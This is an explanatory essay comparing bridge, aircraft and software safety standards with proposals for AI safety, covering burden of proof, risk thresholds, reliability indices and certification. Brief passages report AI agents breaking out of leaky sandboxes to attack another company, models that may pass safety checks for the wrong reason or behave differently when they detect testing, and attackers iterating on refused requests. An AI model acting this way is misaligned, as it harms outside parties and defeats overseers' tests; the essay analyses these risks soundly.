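# Engineering safety standards as an analogy for AI safety

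## What the comparison with bridges, aircraft and reactors claims

Engineering safety standards are the rules that a structure or machine must meet before the public may rely on it. Bridges, airliners and nuclear reactors each have their own standards, with different tests, numerical limits and inspectors. People publicly disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) should have something similar, especially for *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

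People on both sides of the AI safety debate argue from engineering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, calls in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* for developers to have to demonstrate that a system is safe before they can proceed, as with aeroplanes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want frontier development to stop, write in If Anyone Builds It's *A Closer Look at Before and After* that engineers occasionally succeed at the first attempt because they have strong predictive theories, which AI developers lack. Fortune (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared such worries to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* brought the comparison to a wide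 public with an imagined head of safety at Boeing who announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Burden of proof, threshold and knowledge

These comparisons run together three claims, and each can hold where the others fail.

One claim concerns the *burden of proof*. The builder must show that the thing is safe before anyone may use it. For many ordinary goods the burden is reversed. In the United States a manufacturer can sell a new ladder without asking any agency, and it falls to the Consumer Product Safety Commission to show that the ladder is dangerous. Russell wants AI to be treated like aircraft in this respect. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that firms should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. He also denied that a letter he had written with others, against building artificial general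 intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least equal to humans in every respect), was a call for a ban. He said AGI should wait until there is a clear way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

A *threshold* is a number that the risk must stay below. In *'AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct'*, Sinha quotes Russell asking whether people would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of failure, or one in a trillion, when the alternative is extinction. One number may not be enough. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he has called for a separate acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

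The *knowledge* claim is that the builder must understand why the thing works. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on it.

Two familiar examples show that these claims are separate. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970 on clinical evidence, although nobody could say how it worked. The applicants bore the burden of proof and met it without that knowledge. NASA's engineers understood the Space Shuttle in great detail, yet two of its 135 flights killed their crews, a rate that would put any airline out of business.

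The Boeing image mixes a one-in-ten threshold with a lack of knowledge, since the imagined official adds that the company still does not know how to make the aircraft safe. The number goes back to Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and who put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. That is a researcher's judgement, and Axios concedes that inside a laboratory such a figure can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology." An aircraft maker's figures come from component tests and flight records, so it is a mistake to compare the two as if both had been measured. The image does illustrate the burden-of-proof claim, because a safety official who cannot offer any assurance has not met that burden.

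Suppose a device has run *n* times without failing, and each use carries the same independent probability *p* of failure. The chance of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so the record supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of one in a million therefore takes about three million uses without failure, under conditions that match real use. Nobody can collect such a record for an event that would leave no one to keep records, so any estimate of its probability has to come from understanding the parts and how they fail.

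### Why a trained network has no drawing

A bridge starts as a drawing. The engineer chooses each beam and its thickness, and can say what load that thickness is meant to carry. If a colleague asks what would happen without one of the beams, the engineer can calculate the answer.

A *neural network*, the kind of program behind today's frontier models, is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

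*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *b* is another adjustable number, which people usually count among the weights. The result *y* goes to other units. Engineers choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the data and the training method, but not the weights, most of which start as random numbers.

For a language model, training then runs roughly like this. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that really came next and calculates an error *L*. For each weight it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

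*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

The engineers choose the step size *η*. The program repeats this step over an enormous amount of text until the network predicts text well. Further training that rewards the answers the developers want turns the predictor into an assistant.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Anyone who has the file can print them all, but the network is still opaque, because nobody chose any weight for a purpose and so no document lists what each one is for. A behaviour usually depends on a great many weights, each of which usually contributes to many other behaviours, so an engineer cannot remove the part that produces false answers as a mechanic removes a worn brake pad. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, an account of a 2024 meeting at the International Telecommunication Union, records Russell's view that this black-box character makes it hard to apply to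 AI the kind of standards that aircraft and medicines meet.

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that match recognisable concepts, and they can sometimes change what a model writes by altering such a pattern. These findings explain only part of how a model works, and they come after the model has been built, whereas a bridge engineer has the drawings before construction starts.

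### What it means to show that something is safe

The remaining terms come from engineering, and a passenger lift can illustrate them. A *specification* states precisely what a system must and must not do, for example that the lift doors must stay shut unless the car has stopped level with a floor. *Verification* means showing that the system meets the stated requirement. An inspector might try to open the doors between floors, or a programmer might trace every path through the control software. In *formal verification*, the programmer proves mathematically that the software, as described in a model, can never open the doors at the wrong moment. *Validation* means showing that the requirement is the right one for the real use. A lift in a care home could pass every check on its doors and still close them too fast for somebody with a walking frame, because nobody validated the requirement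 it was checked against.

A *safety factor* is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load engineers expect it to bear. If a lift's ropes break at ten tonnes and the full lift weighs one tonne, the safety factor is ten. The margin allows for unknowns, such as a weak batch of steel. A *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour, year or use, so the figure depends on the unit. A lift that makes 200,000 trips a year and sticks twice has a failure rate of two per year, or one per 100,000 trips.

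A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The lift's safety case would use the rope tests, door checks and maintenance plan to argue that the lift is safe enough to carry eight people in this building, but would not cover other uses, such as moving a grand piano.

With AI, the first difficulty is specifying what "safe" means. Russell told Handelsblatt that this is fairly easy for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless somebody wants it to. A general AI system has countless uses and countless ways to do harm, and he thinks hardly anyone could write them all down. He instead proposes *behavioural red lines*, concrete acts that no system may perform, such as copying itself without human permission, posing as a human, or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

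A list of red lines is a partial specification. In his conversation with Sinha, Russell acknowledges that verifying it is hard "because we do not understand how these systems work". Validating it may be harder. In the Handelsblatt interview, he says a rule is effective only if compliance necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The red lines alone do not meet that standard, because a system could comply with all of them and still cause a disaster that nobody had thought to list.

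### The counterclaim that standards follow experience

LeCun's turbojet example illustrates the general objection that people can write a rule against a kind of failure only once someone has seen or foreseen it. Boilers, bridges and aircraft killed a great many people before they had extensive safety rules. Gizmodo reports that LeCun, while at Meta, used this reasoning to argue that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before they were invented.

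The objection claims both that standards have always come after experience and that they cannot come before it. The second claim does not follow even if the first is true, because engineers also learn about failure from calculation and from tests on small or weak versions of a thing. A regulator without a rulebook can still ask the builder for a safety case, judge the argument, and withhold permission. The objection is therefore stronger against detailed technical rules and thresholds, which require knowing what to measure, than against placing the burden of proof on the builder.

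Its defenders reasonably reply that requiring proof nobody knows how to provide amounts to a ban, which would also prevent the experience needed to develop standards. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun describes AI safety as an engineering problem that researchers have not begun to solve, because no good design for a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) exists yet. If he is right, there is not yet a system for which anyone could demand proof of safety. But this position still requires deciding when the demand would become reasonable, and developers may have a dangerous system before anyone agrees that the time has come.

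A further difficulty is that engineers can learn from a failure only if people survive it and investigators can trace its cause. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's remarks saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failed superintelligence to leave nobody alive to investigate. Tracing the cause may also be harder with AI. If investigators find a cracked turbine blade, engineers can redesign it. After misconduct by a neural network, investigators may have logs of everything it did and a complete copy of its weights, yet still be unable to identify a faulty part. Retraining may stop the misconduct in tests, but unless developers can explain why it happened, they do not know whether they have removed the cause or only suppressed it in the cases they tried.

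### When a comparison counts as evidence

A rule that works for reactors won't necessarily work for AI systems just because both are powerful, expensive and frightening. Engineers trust analogies only under strict conditions. For example, they use a small model of a wing in a wind tunnel as an analogy for the full-sized wing. At low speeds, they can check how far to trust the model using the Reynolds number, which is the air's density times its speed times the wing's size, divided by the air's viscosity. If this number is the same for two wings of the same shape, air flows round both in the same pattern. The model is good evidence because the same cause determines the airflow around both wings, and engineers know when this no longer holds.

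Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former safety lead called for "layers of redundancy" in the release of frontier models. Redundancy helps when back-ups fail for different reasons. If two independent pumps each fail once in a thousand demands, both fail together about once in a million. Two copies of one neural network add little protection because they have the same weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. A human reviewer or a lock written in ordinary code may add much more. The nuclear comparison therefore supports the proposal only for layers that fail for different reasons.

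The burden of proof applies to AI most easily, because the reason for it is not technical. Aircraft makers know far more about their aircraft than the passengers who bear the risk, and AI developers are in much the same position relative to the public. A risk threshold applies only to the extent that someone can estimate the risk from AI by methods as good as those behind the original number. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from a difference between the fields, so their case depends on how much AI developers understand, which can't be determined from facts about other machines.

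People can also agree that a system failed and disagree about why. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. NDTV reports that Russell cites the episode as a loss of control. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". He says the agents did what their operators had asked, and the *sandboxes*, the closed computing environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. If he is right, the fault resembles a crack in a reactor's containment building, and established engineering practice applies directly. If the agents' readiness to attack an outside company matters as much as the leak, better sandboxes would fix only one of the two causes. The other would remain in the model's weights, which nobody designed.

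## How bridges are shown to be safe

The case for opening a bridge consists mostly of calculations about its beams, cables and piers. For each part, the designer estimates its strength and the load it will carry, and shows that the strength exceeds the load by a comfortable margin. Tests and inspections then check the calculations against the real structure.

### Load, strength and the margin between them

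The load on a girder includes the weight of the bridge itself, which engineers know fairly accurately, and the weight of the traffic, which they know less well. They have to estimate the heaviest queue of lorries that will stand on the girder during the bridge's design life, which is 75 years in the United States.

For decades, designers in the United States covered all these uncertainties with a single safety factor. *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024), a manual from California's transport department (Caltrans), gives the old factors for structural steel as 1.82 in tension and 2.12 in compression. It attributes such numbers mainly to past experience and judgement. Few of these bridges failed, but the bridge magazine Aspire points out that nobody knew how safe they were.

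The current code, which the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) first published in 1994, has a separate factor for each kind of load. Nowak and Iatsko (2017), in *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*, give the basic rule as

1.25*D* + 1.50*W* + 1.75(*T* + *I*) < *φR*

Here *D* is the weight of the structure, *W* the weight of the road surface, *T* the traffic and *I* the extra force from vehicles in motion. *R* is the calculated strength, and the resistance factor *φ* reduces it where the material or the method of calculation is less dependable. The factor is 1 for steel girders and 0.9 for some concrete beams. If a steel girder carries 40 units of load from the structure, 10 from the road surface and 50 from the traffic and its motion, its strength must be more than 152.5 units. The designer also checks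 that the bridge won't sag or crack too much in daily use, that repeated loading won't break it, and that it will survive an earthquake, a flood or a collision with a ship.

These factors depend on how much strengths and loads vary. Nowak and Iatsko report that the standard deviation of concrete's strength is 17% of the mean for a weak grade and 10% for a very strong one, while for the steel strands inside prestressed concrete it is only 1.5%. Engineers combine the variation in strength and load in the *reliability index*:

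*β* = (mean strength − mean load) / √(*s*² + *q*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the strength and *q* that of the load. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point at which the part fails. If strength and load are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, the probability of failure is Φ(−*β*), the share of a bell curve that lies more than *β* standard deviations below its mean.

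Suppose a girder has a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, so its safety factor is 2. If strength and load each have a standard deviation of 20, the index is 100/√(400 + 400), or about 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 1 in 5,000. If the load's standard deviation is 40 instead, the safety factor is still 2, but the index drops to 100/√(400 + 1,600), or about 2.2, and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 80. The designer could restore the original index by raising the mean strength to about 258, but would only know to do this after measuring how much the load varies.

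The target in the AASHTO code is a reliability index of 3.5. AASHTO (2010) equates this with a 2 in 10,000 chance that the load will exceed the strength over 75 years, or 2.7 in a million per year. These figures are for a single part, such as a girder, and a bridge can often survive the loss of one because the neighbouring parts take up its load.

According to Caltrans, researchers chose the target index of 3.5 by collecting plans of about 200 existing bridges, calculating the index that each design implied, and picking a value typical of past practice. They did not derive it from a theory of acceptable risk. Guidance from the National Academies uses the same reasoning, that a new code need not demand a larger margin if existing structures have performed acceptably. Caltrans accordingly describes the index as a "comparative indicator", useful for showing that one group of bridges is safer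 than another.

The original calculation used a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks. Nowak and Iatsko repeated it with the weights of 34 million vehicles from 37 places in 18 states. The index was again about 3.5, so the early estimate of the traffic was good enough.

### Testing before opening and inspection afterwards

Builders can make mistakes that no calculation shows. In a *proof load* test, engineers put a known heavy load on the finished bridge, often a row of loaded lorries, and measure how far the deck sinks. In the example above, with both deviations at 20, a girder that has carried a test load of 150 cannot be one of the rare girders too weak to carry it, so its probability of failure falls from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

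A load test shows only how a bridge responds to the kind of load the engineers apply. The Passerelle Solférino, a footbridge over the Seine, opened in 1999 after 150 people had danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal any tendency to vibrate. It still swayed under the crowd on opening day, and the authorities closed it, as the engineering historian Henry Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004). The designers had not allowed for the small sideways push in every walker's step.

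Bridges also weaken with age, so American rules require inspectors to check most road bridges at least every two years. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* reports that shortly before an overpass near Montreal collapsed in 2006, people saw puddles and falling lumps of concrete, and drivers felt bumps at the joints. Inspection works when damage becomes visible before the bridge fails and somebody has the authority to close the road.

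### What engineers learned from four failures

The Tay Bridge in Scotland was the longest in the world when it opened in 1878. In December 1879 a storm blew its highest girders into the river along with a train carrying, by Petroski's count, 75 passengers. The court of inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing and fastenings. The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what may have struck the bridge that night. Researchers later enlarged photographs of the wreck and found many broken iron lugs, which suggests that passing trains had been loosening the structure for months. Engineers kept building bridges of this type, but they paid more attention to detail and designed for much stronger winds.

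A cantilever bridge at Quebec with a record span of 1,800 feet collapsed during construction in 1907, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. The engineers had lengthened the span without properly recalculating the weight of the steel. A royal commission found that the project was badly organised. The consulting engineer supervised it from a distance, and the chief designer had no field experience to help interpret the warning signs.

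The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in the state of Washington, did not foresee the way it would fail. According to Earth magazine's *Washington suffers a pair of debilitating bridge failures*, the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a conventional suspension bridge, but the federal agency paying for most of the project insisted on hiring Leon Moisseiff, whose design was lighter, narrower and cheaper. The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Moisseiff's design fully met the accepted theory of the time, according to the state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

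The Tacoma bridge twisted too slowly to fit the explanation physics textbooks often give for its collapse, which is resonance. In resonance, an outside force pushes a structure in time with its natural rhythm, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. A steady wind has no such rhythm, although it sheds swirls of air, called vortices, from the edge of a deck at regular intervals. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, point out that the Tacoma deck would have shed about one vortex per second at that wind speed, whereas the bridge twisted once every five seconds.

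The accepted explanation is *aeroelastic flutter*, in which the deck's own movement produces the force that keeps it moving. In simplified form, the equation for the twisting of the deck is

*m x*″ + (*c* − *a*) *x*′ + *k x* = 0

where *x* is the angle of twist, *x*′ its speed and *x*″ its acceleration. The number *m* stands for the deck's inertia, *k* for its stiffness and *c* for the friction that damps the motion. The number *a* measures how hard the disturbed air pushes the deck in the direction in which it is already turning. In a light wind *c* is larger than *a* and every twist dies away. Above a critical wind speed *a* is larger, and the slightest twist grows. The strength of the steel does not appear in the equation, so a girder of stronger but equally stiff steel would have begun to flutter at the same wind speed.

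Green and Unruh describe a model of the airflow in which a vortex forms each time the twisting deck passes through level, then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. The vortex adds energy to the twisting if it crosses the deck within one twisting cycle. For a deck 39 feet wide that twists every five seconds, this gives a critical wind speed of about 21 miles per hour, half the wind speed on the day of the collapse.

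That leaves open why the violent twisting began only at about ten that morning, after the bridge had been rippling up and down for hours. WSDOT points to a cable band that slipped at mid-span. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) instead attributes the change to the structure's nonlinear behaviour, and cites an earlier researcher's view that there is no consensus on the cause. Engineers didn't need to settle this to prevent a repetition. They made decks stiffer or more streamlined, and the US government now requires a wind-tunnel test of a model for any bridge built with federal money.

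London's Millennium Bridge failed in a similar way in June 2000, but people caused the motion instead of wind. Up to 2,000 people were on it at once on opening day, and it swayed so much that many clung to the rails. The owners closed it two days later. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, which engineered the bridge, describes tests in which people walked on moving platforms in laboratories and then on the bridge itself. Arup found that the average sideways force from each walker was proportional to the sideways speed of the deck, *F* = *KV*. With *N* walkers, the bridge's damping falls from *c* to *c* − *NK*, so the bridge is steady until *N* reaches *c*/*K*, after which the swaying grows. Arup added 37 dampers to raise *c*, and the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2002) reports tests of the repair with crowds of up to 2,000.

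Arup thought that walkers pushed in time with the Millennium Bridge because they fell into step with it. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) reviewed about 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds and found little evidence that walkers had fallen into step. It argues that people walking out of step also feed energy into the sway as they try to keep their balance, and that if they fall into step, they do so later. The dampers work whichever explanation is right, because Arup had measured the walkers' force directly.

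### Stretching a proven design

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of structural accidents. Brady gives the number of accidents as 143 in *The 30 year failure cycle*. Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers in the major bridge collapses had provided all the strength the accepted method required, and that the cause was "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Designers remember what their method assumes while a type of bridge is new, but after years of success they forget the assumptions and build longer or lighter versions, until an effect that used to be negligible becomes critical.

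Petroski extended the argument to the Millennium Bridge in an essay for AISC (2006), observing that its designers, like other footbridge designers, had assumed that people load a bridge only vertically. Tacoma fits the pattern just as well. The Tay is a weaker example, since none of its spans was longer than others of the time, and a low estimate of the wind and poor workmanship explain much of its collapse.

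Sibly and Walker also noticed that the major collapses came about 30 years apart, perhaps because each generation of engineers fails to pass on what it knows, though they admitted the interval could be a coincidence. Petroski used it to predict a disaster around 2000, most likely to a cable-stayed bridge. None came, and he counted the swaying footbridges instead, although they had not collapsed. The evidence for a 30-year cycle is thin, but the explanation of how designers come to exceed the limits of their assumptions does not depend on it.

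The reliability index covers only the kinds of failure that somebody has included in the calculation. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010), a review of a book by the German engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes him as finding hardly any modern failure that more detailed calculation would have prevented. In most cases the designers had never considered that kind of failure, or somebody had been reckless.

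This history only partly supports the view that safety rules have to wait for accidents, because relevant experience already existed and nobody had turned it into a rule. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his bridges against wind. By the 1930s, the leading designers blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and bad workmanship. Similarly, Belykh and colleagues trace reports of footbridges swaying sideways under crowds back to 1972, but Arup's engineers found no published measurement of the crowd's sideways force that they could have used in a design.

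### Applying the method to AI

Critics of AI developers say that AI has no equivalent of a safety factor, because nobody knows which quantity to double to make a model safer. They are currently right about a neural network's own behaviour. A developer can double the number of safety tests, or the number of training examples of good conduct, but can't calculate how either changes the probability of a disaster. A reliability index needs a strength and a load in the same unit, with a measured scatter for each, and nobody has defined these for a model's honesty. These methods are easier to apply to the equipment around a model. For example, an operator who knows how much computing power an agent needs for its task can set a hard limit slightly above that.

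Bridge designers once had the same problem with flutter. Before 1940 they had no margin against it because they did not know that the critical wind speed mattered. Now they can calculate or measure that speed and keep it well above the strongest wind they expect. AI researchers may find similar quantities, but until they do, borrowing the number 3.5 or the word "margin" from bridge codes does not strengthen an argument that a model is safe.

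AI developers also lack a record like the one AASHTO's researchers used to set their target, which covered some 200 bridges that had carried ordinary traffic without trouble. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new model can do things that its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's record is weak evidence about it. Arup's engineers similarly warned that a bridge's satisfactory performance under small crowds is no guide to what happens once the critical number of people is on the deck. AI researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used, such as the change in load when the opening-day crowd walked onto the London footbridge. Rapid change may also make AI developers less likely to learn from failures. *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (Petroski,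 1995) observes that engineers seem to have heeded the lessons of failure least during long periods of rapid technical change.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, an online essay, draws a more hopeful comparison. Engineers rarely build the same bridge twice, and the essay argues that they don't need to build one 100 times to know it will be safe, so long as the blueprints are sufficient. It argues that AI researchers could likewise work out how to control a very capable system before building one, and so succeed the first time that failure would be irreversible. The essay is right about bridges. A new bridge can be safe at the first attempt because its steel has been tested extensively and its type has a long history.

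The argument depends on knowing when the blueprints are sufficient. Moisseiff's blueprints satisfied the best theory available and were still insufficient, just as a valid mathematical proof can rest on a false assumption. Engineers do not yet have a blueprint that would let them predict how a neural network will behave in a new situation. The essay accepts that such knowledge has to come first, and its main concern is that companies will build the system before anyone has it.

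People who write bridge codes assume that the designer wants the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to collapse could probably satisfy every written check and put the flaw where no check applies. AI developers presumably want their models to be safe, but training only searches for weights that score well, and some of those may pass a safety check for the wrong reason. A check that is adequate for an honest engineer's design may therefore be too weak for a trained model.

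The formula for the reliability index treats a bridge's strength and its load as independent, so heavy lorries are no more likely to cross a girder with a bad weld than a sound one. The crowd on the Millennium Bridge did react to the structure, but in a fixed way that Arup could measure, and after the repair nobody on the deck was trying to find another way to shake it. People who attack AI models do search for new ways to make them fail. If 1 in every 5,000 possible requests makes a model misbehave, someone who picks requests at random will need about 5,000 attempts on average to find one. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer, and can then publish the successful request for anyone to use. The failure rate for that attacker is therefore not 1 in 5,000, and developers can only estimate it by having skilled people attack the model, and by repeating the exercise after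 every repair.

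## How aircraft are certified and how flying became safe

Aircraft designers cannot add as much spare material as bridge designers, because the aircraft has to lift every extra kilogram. The usual safety factor for an airliner's structure is only 1.5. An airliner also depends on pumps, sensors and computers, some of which will fail in service however well the maker builds them. Certification therefore concentrates on whether the aircraft can keep flying when these parts fail.

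### The one-in-a-billion rule

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the maker has to show the regulator that the aircraft meets the safety rules. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how makers can do this for the aircraft's systems in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The maker lists the possible *failure conditions*, such as the loss of all brakes, and classifies each by the harm it could do, because more harmful conditions must be rarer.

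| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

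The billion comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

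10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA's limit for each catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion per flight hour, rests on two guesses: that aircraft systems cause a tenth of serious accidents, and that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft certified with it have had an acceptable record, much as the American bridge code uses a reliability index chosen to match bridges already standing. The FAA also warns manufacturers that a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

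Separately, the rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive.

Engineers often analyze combinations of failures by drawing a *fault tree*. They write the catastrophe at the top and work down to the events that could cause it, joining them with AND where all must happen and with OR where any one is enough. The probabilities of independent events multiply at an AND, and small probabilities roughly add at an OR. Suppose three hydraulic systems move an aircraft's control surfaces, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion hours, a thousand times better than the rule requires. But if a single event that cuts all three sets of pipes happens once in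 100 million hours, the total probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times the rule's limit. Adding a fourth system with pipes alongside the others would not help, because the same event would cut those too.

In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew used the two remaining engines to steer to Sioux City, where 112 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. Designers now take more care to keep backup systems apart, and the FAA has separate rules for engine debris.

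### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

A manufacturer can find out how often a pump fails by running many pumps until they wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when an input triggers a mistake that has been in the program since it was written. Because such inputs turn up irregularly, engineers can still describe the failures by an average rate per hour. The 3/*n* rule for uses without failure then applies to hours as well, so *T* hours without failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than about 3/*T*. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore requires 3 billion hours without failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft would need 342 years, and nobody could change the software in that time without weakening the evidence.

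Concorde shows how little a clean safety record can prove. It carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but it made only about 80,000 flights in that time, enough to show only that the risk of a fatal accident was below about 1 in 27,000 per flight. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed outside Paris and killed 113 people.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was to extrapolate from how much a program improves as developers remove bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet an airliner's requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

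The bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculate that, for someone with no prior opinion of a program, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for 1,000 more and a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion more.

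A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced a reliable enough program in all of *n* projects, then by the same reasoning the probability of success in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

Since redundancy works for pumps, some engineers have tried it for software. Separate teams write the same program, and the computer goes by the majority. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would allow. An input that is difficult for one team tends to be difficult for the others. If *q* is the probability that a newly written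 version fails on a given input, then the probability that two versions both fail is

average of *q*² = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

Suppose versions of a program fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs on average, and all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where one version in ten fails. Two versions will then fail together on 1 in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies when an AI company uses one model to check another. Developers train different models on much of the same text, so the checker may well fail on the same inputs that the first model got wrong.

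The reliability of some software is easier to measure. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

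Language models are not clearly another exception, even though a developer can run thousands of copies at once and test them on an enormous number of requests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when tests become easy to run, the main doubt is whether they can be trusted, rather than how many there are. Somebody has to decide whether each answer was safe, and a judge that is wrong once in 10,000 answers cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion. The test requests must also resemble real ones, and unlike a flight computer, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

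### What regulators ask of software instead

The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it asks for *development assurance*, which is evidence that the maker worked in a way likely to catch mistakes. It expects more rigour where a failure would do more harm. For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, published in 2011. Its predecessor had been the main route to approval for about two decades, according to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes DO-178C's guidance as objectives for the development process, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that the maker has met them.

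Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists five software levels, based on the consequences of failure. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for software whose failure cannot affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of the level A objectives.

One of the strictest requirements for level A is that testers show that every condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains. Suppose a program opens the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. The testers try the case where both conditions are true and the two cases where only one is true, so they need three of the four combinations. With 20 conditions joined in this way, they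 need 21 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

This works because programmers write a program's behaviour into its decisions. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a loop of multiplication and addition, so a handful of inputs may exercise all of it, whatever the weights are. Engineers who want to use neural networks for collision avoidance have therefore had to look for other evidence.

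It is unclear how much assurance the standard gives even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the older version as a demand for a very low failure probability followed, since nobody could prove it, by "some other, insufficient method of certification". They disagree with people who have since cited their work to defend this practice on the ground that regulators can't ask for the impossible. Littlewood and Strigini think regulators should admit how limited their confidence is, and then either keep the system out of service or openly accept a higher risk, at least in its early years, as a political decision. A government would have the same choice if the maker of a frontier model could not prove it safe.

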